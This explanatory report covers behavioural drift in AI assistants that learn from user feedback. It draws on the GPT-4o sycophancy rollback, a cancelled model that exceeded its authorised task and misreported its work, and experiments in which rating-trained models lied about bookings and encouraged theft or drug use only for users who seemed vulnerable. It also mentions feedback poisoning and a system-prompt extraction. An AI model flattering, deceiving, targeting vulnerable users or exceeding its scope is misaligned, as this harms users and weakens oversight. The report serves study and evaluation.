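# Detecting and Disclosing Behavioural Drift in AI Assistants That Learn from User Feedback

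## How a deployed assistant's behaviour can change

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. Its developer runs it on the company's own servers and keeps changing it while people use it. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed assistant responds to the same kind of request, whether or not anyone intended it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, use the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that can break behaviour an application relies on. People can apply the wider definition without knowing the company's intentions, which users rarely know.

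A provider trains or serves a model, as OpenAI does with the models in ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer uses a model to build a product, such as a travel agency's booking helper. One company can be both.

### The parts of an assistant

An assistant is built around a language model, which consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

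In pre-training, the provider adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The resulting model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two stages that follow. The provider first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the provider scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. One may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it, and the provider has to decide how much each should count. A checkpoint is a saved copy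 of the weights from one point in training.

Training gives the assistant a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response or action in a given situation. The probability of response y to request x is written π(y | x). Drift is a change in these probabilities between two dates for the same request.

Users always deal with more than the model's weights. The provider or deployer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reprints the prompt for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, which includes the words "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The model also runs inside a harness, the software that manages its tools, settings, memory and context (the text the model receives as input). Memory here means notes or past conversations that the harness stores for one user and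 later feeds back to the model.

An assistant also often has more than one model and needs a way to choose between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked one of them for each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models by hand, so the choice of model could drift with user behaviour. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later removed automatic routing for free users and those on its $5 plan. By December 2026, the model that answered a ChatGPT request depended largely on the user's plan, the model they had selected and their remaining allowance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can also still switch models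 automatically for safety.

### Routes of change

Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "I want to quit my job and open a bakery with my savings. Is that a good idea?" The assistant currently asks how many months of rent the savings would cover and warns that a new shop may lose money for a year. Several things could change that reply.

The provider might train new weights on user feedback. Feedback-driven learning uses people's ratings, edits or follow-up messages as a training signal or as stored memory. If users who plan to open a bakery give a thumbs-up to encouragement more often than to awkward questions about rent, a reward signal built from those ratings makes encouragement more likely. Telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them is called sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Retraining can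 also be quick. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can ship a checkpoint trained on user reactions as often as every five hours.

New weights can also come from training with another aim, such as better arithmetic or a lower running cost. Training rarely affects only the behaviour it targets. An update meant to improve arithmetic might turn the bakery reply into a cash-flow table and drop the warning about the first year. OpenAI found that rewards intended for the Nerdy personality had also made goblin metaphors more common in conversations where nobody had selected that personality.

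A change in how a model is deployed can alter its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. A new line in the system prompt asking for shorter answers might lead the assistant to drop the warning. A lower reasoning-effort setting, which limits how long the model works on a problem before answering, might lead it to keep the warning but skip the calculation that supported it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant in spring 2026 to changes of this kind.

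The serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines, can also go wrong. Anthropic had three overlapping faults in August and September 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted the output of three models, and a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Chishti and colleagues mention stray non-English characters among the symptoms. The answer to the bakery question might have been sensible advice with a few foreign letters in the middle of a sentence, or it might have been normal, depending on which machine handled the request.

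Memory changes the assistant for one person at a time. Suppose the user mentioned last month that the bakery was a lifelong dream and that relatives' doubts had been hurtful. The harness stores this, the model receives it with the new question, and the reply is softer. Another person who types the same words on the same day still gets the warning. A provider that tests only with blank accounts would find no difference. There is little evidence so far that this matters on a large scale. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

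In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes by where they occur. The model layer covers the weights, and the system layer covers components such as prompts, safety filters, tools and routing. The surface layer covers differences between, for example, a company's chatbot and the version it sells to developers. They point out that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many changes happen at the system layer. For scoring purposes, they define a silent update as a change to behaviour or to the system that the provider does not disclose for a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety filter therefore counts even if the weights are untouched, and the system can change while the model name stays the same.

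### Drift, chance and changed use

Someone who asks the bakery question twice in a minute will probably get two different replies even though the assistant has not drifted, because the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the policy assigns.

Engineers can turn this randomness off by setting a number called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York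 City".

Rounding causes these differences. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds, even after some optimisation, compared with 26 for the original.

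Two different answers on two dates are weak evidence of drift, because an unchanged model can also give different answers. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much apparent drift is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that unchanged versions of OpenAI's models disagreed with themselves at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of that size between, say, March and June would mean very little.

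A change in what people ask can also look like drift. In 2025 OpenAI observed more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. If more people ask about divorce and fewer about spreadsheets, the average answer in the provider's logs becomes more consoling, even if the policy is frozen. Testing both versions on the same requests removes this problem, which is why the definition of drift includes the phrase "the same kind of request". Changed use still matters, though, because mild flattery that did little harm in advice about fonts may do considerable harm in advice about medication.

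Changes in users' expectations can also make an unchanged assistant seem worse. Someone impressed by an assistant in January may be irritated by the same mistakes in June, after seeing them many times. Complaints arrive all the time for reasons like this, and Anthropic found the first reports about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Expectations can also rest on a misunderstanding of the product. Fortune (2025) reported that when GPT-5 came out, many users thought it was a single model, when it was several models behind a router.

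Outsiders have a hard time telling these explanations apart. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next, which they read as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. They may be right, but with so few runs, chance seems about as good an explanation. They concede that a deployer usually cannot tell new weights from a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness.

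### Improvements that count as drift

None of this makes drift a fault in itself. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure for cases where the possible outcomes fall into a few types, such as answering, declining, or passing the request to a person:

$$D = P(\text{old}(x) \neq \text{new}(x))$$

Here old(x) and new(x) are the types of outcome that the versions before and after an update give for x, a request picked at random from a test collection, and D is the probability that the two differ. If D is 0.03, three requests in a hundred end differently after the update. Some of those three may have ended badly before, so engineers can use the comparison only to find requests to inspect. D also doesn't measure changes within a type of outcome. A reply that warns about the bakery and one that gushes over it both count as "answer", so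 switching from one to the other leaves D at zero. Under the framework, engineers should therefore pair D with a score for correctness on the particular task.

An update can improve an assistant's average performance and still make it fail a task that the older version handled, which researchers call a negative flip. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, one request asked for output in JSON, a data format that other programs read, but some of the data was missing. The older Haiku 3.5 produced the output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. That may be the wiser response, but it breaks a deployer's product if the software expects a filled-in record.

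The same update can be better for some users and worse for others. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it reported that the updated model gave 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on an internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts. The update also made the tone of quick and slow answers more alike, which is a loss for users who liked the quick answers brisk. In October 2026, GPT-6 began mixing text with diagrams and interactive elements, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A setting reduces the visuals but does not restore a text-only mode. Many users presumably enjoy the visuals, but they are a nuisance for someone who pastes every answer into a plain-text file.

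### Checks before and after release

Providers have a fairly standard set of checks. Before release, they run offline tests, which send stored requests to the new version and score its answers without involving users. A regression suite is a fixed set of these tests, run on each new version to find what became worse or merely different. In expert trials, staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right; OpenAI calls these "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test for harmful answers, sometimes with testers who try to provoke them.

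The provider then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one, and compares ratings, preferences and patterns of use between the groups. This catches problems that no stored request would reveal, but it has the same weakness as the ratings, because the flattering version wins if people enjoy hearing that their bakery will thrive.

In a gradual rollout, the provider gives the new version to a growing share of users, so a fault reaches few people at first. During a soak period, the provider holds the change at one stage for a while to give slow problems time to appear.

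Whether monitoring after release catches a change in behaviour depends largely on what the provider or deployer monitors. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, describes a hypothetical travel assistant that is instructed to list non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores this instruction. The software throws no error and responds as fast as ever, so a dashboard of errors and response times shows no problem for weeks while customer satisfaction falls. Only repeated scoring of the assistant's answers would catch the change early.

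The last resort is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. Providers can do this with their own models, but a deployer cannot return to a version the provider has withdrawn, however much testing it does.

A change can pass all of these checks undetected. A provider can also notice a change, or make one deliberately, and tell nobody outside the company. For any particular change, we therefore need to find out how someone noticed it and whom the provider told.

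## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. Most of what outsiders know about what happened inside OpenAI comes from those two posts and from employees who later spoke to the New York Times, and the accounts differ on some points.

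### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness after that. It began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Meanwhile, users were posting examples of the model's behaviour on social media, as BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) recounts. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT was supporting outright delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

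By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the older version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April. For about a day, then, two people using "GPT-4o" could be talking to models with different weights under the same name.

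On Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", not just the latest. The Decoder, drawing on the New York Times investigation, later reported that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems. Testing each version only against the one before can miss gradual drift, because a model that becomes slightly more flattering with every update never looks much worse than its predecessor. Engineers can avoid this by also holding each version to a fixed standard, such as a minimum score on a sycophancy test.

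### How flattery came to pay

OpenAI's engineers separately test many small adjustments to training, combine the ones they want, and evaluate the combined model for launch. The candidates for the April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One change added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

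A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward for a response y is a weighted sum:

$$R(y) = (1 - w)\,P(y) + w\,T(y)$$

Here P is the primary score, T is the score based on thumbs, and w is the weight on thumbs. For the bakery question, a cautious reply might have P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and a gushing one P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. The cautious reply scores higher with no weight on thumbs (0.8 to 0.6) and still does with w = 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66).

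Now suppose another adjustment adds 0.1 to the reward for gushing replies. The cautious reply still scores higher with this change alone, by 0.8 to 0.7, but scores lower once the thumbs signal is added, by 0.74 to 0.76. An engineer who tested either change alone would see training still favour the cautious reply, and would have no reason to expect the combination to reverse that.

Real training shifts probabilities a little at a time across many prompts, so the model would become more flattering gradually, and more so on some subjects than on others. OpenAI was also cautious about its explanation, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". One could check by retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, but OpenAI described no such experiment in either post.

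The two posts also differ on thumbs ratings. On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. On 2 May, it said that this update had added a reward signal based on the ratings, and described that signal as one of several possible causes. OpenAI may have used the ratings less directly before. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog entry also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found the first post "relatively thin". He welcomed the second but was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings in this way earlier, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

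### What the checks found before launch

The offline test results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. OpenAI later judged that the tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and direct harm by malicious users. Someone who asks whether to open a bakery isn't malicious, and no rule forbids an encouraging answer. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but used those evaluations more to track progress than to block launches.

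None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company intended. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but had not made any of that work part of the launch process.

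The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. In OpenAI's account, some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its changed tone and style, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in the hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes a sharper warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member recalls that the team thought the candidate version, known internally as HH, was off and too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

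Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. OpenAI concedes that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But if the employees are right, "slightly off" understates the concern, because people whose job was to judge the model's tone had already named the fault before launch.

OpenAI reported that the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI chose to follow these results despite the unease of some of its testers, and a week later called this "the wrong call". According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper's investigation drew on more than 40 current and former employees, and the A/B results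 led the company to overrule the tone team.

### Why a test of approval missed it

Flattery that users enjoy raises the scores in an A/B test like OpenAI's, so a bigger trial would not have helped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 70% of rated replies from the old version and 72% from the flattering version. With 10,000 rated replies in each group, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance) is about 0.64 percentage points. The observed gap is about three times that, so engineers could be fairly confident that it was real. With a million rated replies in each group, the gap is about 31 times the standard error. Flattery causes the gap in both cases, so more data would only make the engineers surer that they should ship the flattering version. The extra approval can also hide other losses. A version that is slightly worse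 at arithmetic might still win if its replies are nicer.

The test wasn't independent of the training either, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up when deciding whether to release it. A good score was some evidence that the training had worked as designed, but little evidence that the design was sound.

The user also rates the bakery reply seconds after reading it, but finds out about the rent over the following year. OpenAI admitted on 29 April that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but I suspect it would do less about flattery they keep enjoying, because the daily returns that the employees described are already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did well on them.

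Users complained within days, which seems inconsistent with the idea that they liked the update, but there are several possible explanations. The trial was small, and an average can hide a minority who hate the change. Someone may enjoy one flattering reply but find fifty irritating. People may also have learned to spot the pattern from other users' screenshots. OpenAI did not publish the A/B figures in either post, so outsiders can't tell which of these factors mattered most. The complaints were more informative than thumbs ratings because people quoted the replies and explained what was wrong with them.

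None of this is a reason to stop assigning users to groups at random. Engineers could keep the two groups and have trained graders score a sample of replies from each for sycophancy, regardless of what users thought of the replies. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals.

Six weeks later, a different signal helped OpenAI detect a problem with another model, o4-mini. On 6 June 2025, the company announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had rolled back an o4-mini snapshot deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not explain the flags, but they presumably mark text that may break its rules, which a reply can do even when the user is pleased with it. The monitoring still caught the problem only after release.

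### What OpenAI told users

Altman announced the April update on X in one line, writing that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". In a one-paragraph release note on 25 April, OpenAI listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were supposed to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI did not mention the new reward signal or any known limitations. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the company gave no benchmark results, on the grounds that such improvements are hard to quantify. The update was not yet available through the API, so at that point it affected ChatGPT users but not the products that developers had built on OpenAI's models.

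OpenAI later wrote that it had not "proactively" announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It had disclosed more than this suggests, since anyone who looked could find the date and the name of the model, though not the important change in behaviour.

A more candid note might not have helped much, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and could not disclose a shift it had not detected. It had run into this difficulty in August 2024, when it told users that it would like to say exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

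Users had few other ways to find out. When BGR's reporter asked ChatGPT on Monday whether it was sycophantic, it first denied it, then changed its answer after searching the web and finding the complaints. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and compared them to look for the cause.

OpenAI was much more open afterwards. In its release note of 29 April, it gave sycophancy as the reason for the reversal, and it later added links to both posts.

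### The promises and the later record

In the post of 2 May, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and to consider an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try some models early. Finally, it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it did so unevenly in its later release notes.

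The clearest public evidence on blocking a release came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it told users about the work it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

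Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for keeping to the authorised scope and one for reporting its own actions. OpenAI acted on this regression before release. In May 2025, the company was still using deception evaluations mainly to track progress, but by September 2026 poor results on deception and scope could stop the release of a flagship model.

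The cancellation is real progress on the promise, but it involved a different kind of fault. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is more obviously dangerous than a chatbot that overpraises a business plan. OpenAI also reportedly based the decision on evaluation results. In April 2025 the evaluations had looked good and only some of the testers were uneasy, so the cancellation doesn't show what OpenAI would do if that happened again.

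Other reported delays are harder to connect to the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. That doesn't establish that the assistant's personality or tone was the reason either time. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it did so to secure the training systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use, so such a check can now come well before the launch decision.

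The public record probably leaves out some blocked launches, because outsiders might not know if OpenAI had quietly held back an update for being too flattering. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The cancellation did not cover the whole 6.1 family, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra in Codex and ChatGPT Work on 26 October 2026.

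## Experiments with assistants that learn from ratings and memory

The year before the GPT-4o incident, academic researchers tested how training only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affects a model. They used a model much smaller than GPT-4o and simulated users instead of real ones.

### Training a model to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about eight billion weights. It had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their settings. In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drinking. In booking conversations, users wanted a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error users could not see. The remaining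 conversations were about politics and about risky choices, such as whether to try smoking.

In each round of training, the model talked to a batch of simulated users, and a second language model, acting as the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then updated the weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs data because it doesn't need two competing answers to the same prompt. The updated model then talked to the next batch, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

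Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. One therapy user, a pharmacist, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model replied, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." The booking assistant learned to report successful bookings that it had not made, because users gave low ratings when it mentioned an error. The result for risky choices is weaker evidence, because the researchers set up the experiment so that users who took the harmful option enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

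### Harm confined to a few users

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. They gave the model notes about each user, similar to the stored memory of a commercial assistant. For vulnerable users, the notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when the model encouraged their bad habits. For the other users, the notes implied that they were independent, and they rated sensible advice more highly.

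Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this because its responses depend on the whole input, including the notes. Training would discourage a model from encouraging everyone to gamble, since that would please a few users and annoy the rest, but encouraging only the users who seem gullible gets good ratings from both groups.

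A small calculation with invented numbers shows how well an average can hide this. Suppose the new version gives harmful replies to vulnerable users 80% of the time and never gives them to anyone else. The overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.016$$

or 1.6%. That is smaller than the differences that the null tests described earlier found between samples from unchanged models, so an engineer who compared the two versions across all users might well dismiss it as noise. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with vulnerable users, eight of them harmful. If the engineer instead tested 50 conversations with vulnerable users, about 40 would be harmful, which nobody could miss. The average rating would be no help at all, because the harmful replies push it up.

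Results therefore have to be split by type of user, but engineers can only do this if they know which types matter. Williams and colleagues worried that a note calling someone gullible made the model's task too easy, so they tried other cues, now with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. A provider might think to test for gullible users, but would be unlikely to test for a trait like favourite colour. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It did so imperfectly, giving harmful responses in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

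### Tests and remedies that fell short

The researchers ran their trained models on two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The other checks whether its comments on a poem or argument become kinder when the user claims to have written it. Models trained only on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. The likely reason is that the test prompts contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

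Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the public tests. This made the remaining harm harder to detect, because a provider that relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

Filtering the training data was more promising. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. They tried four versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, with lines such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this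 weather?" The filter let many of these replies through, even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful material, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

The model still gave harmful advice when it was made to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the advice as good for the user, including when it recommended that a recovering addict take methamphetamine to get through a week of work.

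A language model used as a judge could recognise the blatant cases in therapy and politics but was less reliable on the subtler ones. To find such cases, the judge needed conversations like those the model being judged had trained on. Providers have these conversations and outside testers usually don't, which is a strong reason to expect providers to run this check themselves.

### What real users might change

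Nobody knows whether 2% of real users would reward an assistant for encouraging an addiction. Real people rate few of the replies they receive, and they do so for many different reasons, while the simulated users produced a usable score for every conversation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played both the assistant and the user in three of the four settings, so it may have partly learned to please a copy of itself. Commercial providers combine many reward signals, and a signal for accuracy or safety might have limited the effect of the ratings. Companies such as Cursor train on real users' reactions, but deliberately exposing people with addictions to a model like this one would be hard to justify ethically.

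It is also unclear whether larger or newer models would behave the same way. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But all of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might resist the pressure better, or it might be better at spotting which users to flatter.

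Some evidence comes from real people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This shows that people can approve of such an adviser, but not that training on ratings would produce one, because the researchers set the objective themselves. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions.

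A minority of users can also change the answers that everyone gets. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to spread false information through a model's responses, even when the feedback comes from ordinary users who can only rate what the model has written. Engineers could detect this drift from any account, but only if they asked the model about the affected subject.

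### When training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which training on preferences makes a model more agreeable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the provider usually collects people's choices between pairs of responses, trains a reward model to predict those choices, and then trains the assistant to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

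Take a request x in which the user holds a false belief, for example that new bakeries always make a profit in their first year. Let A(x, y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Call the policy before this training π_base(y | x) and the learned reward r(x, y). The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and β = 0 leaves the policy as it was. If training works perfectly, the new policy is

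$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where e is about 2.718 and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response becomes more or less likely according to its reward.

Now let p₁ be the original probability of an agreeing response and p₀ = 1 − p₁ the probability of a correcting one. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over correcting ones, counting each response as often as the original policy would give it. Then Z = p₁m₁ + p₀m₀, and the probability of agreement changes by

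$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{p_1\, p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

If the original model sometimes gives each kind of response, everything here except m₁ − m₀ is positive. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For very light training, this condition means that agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose the original model endorses the belief about bakeries 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for every agreeing response and 0 for every correcting one. With β = 1, m₁ is 2.718, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.344. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.718 / 1.344, or about 0.20, so agreement doubles to 40%. With β = 3, it reaches 83%. If the rewards are reversed, β = 1 reduces agreement to 8%. Because the change contains the factor p₁p₀, a model that almost never endorses the false belief at first will change little under light training.

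More training can also reverse the direction of drift. Suppose every correcting response earns 0.5, and nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 while the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 3. Agreeing responses then average only 0.3, and with β = 0.1 agreement falls from 20% to 19.8%. With β = 2 it rises to 79%, because the exponential weights the few charming responses heavily. An engineer who tested an early checkpoint might conclude that training was making the model slightly more honest.

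The reward model gets its bias from the people who supply the preferences. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can represent those preferences exactly, the average reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of people choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one is positive. Log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every comparison, the log-odds is about 0.41 and the reward favours agreement. But a few comparisons in which people strongly prefer the correcting response can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer the agreeing one, so counting how many comparisons favour each response can be misleading.

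They also suggest that the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer responses that share it. This is a conjecture, but thumbs ratings in a chatbot do come from the people who wrote the requests.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. This experiment supports the theory's prediction about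 the direction of the effect, but the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so its exact figures won't carry over to a commercial assistant.

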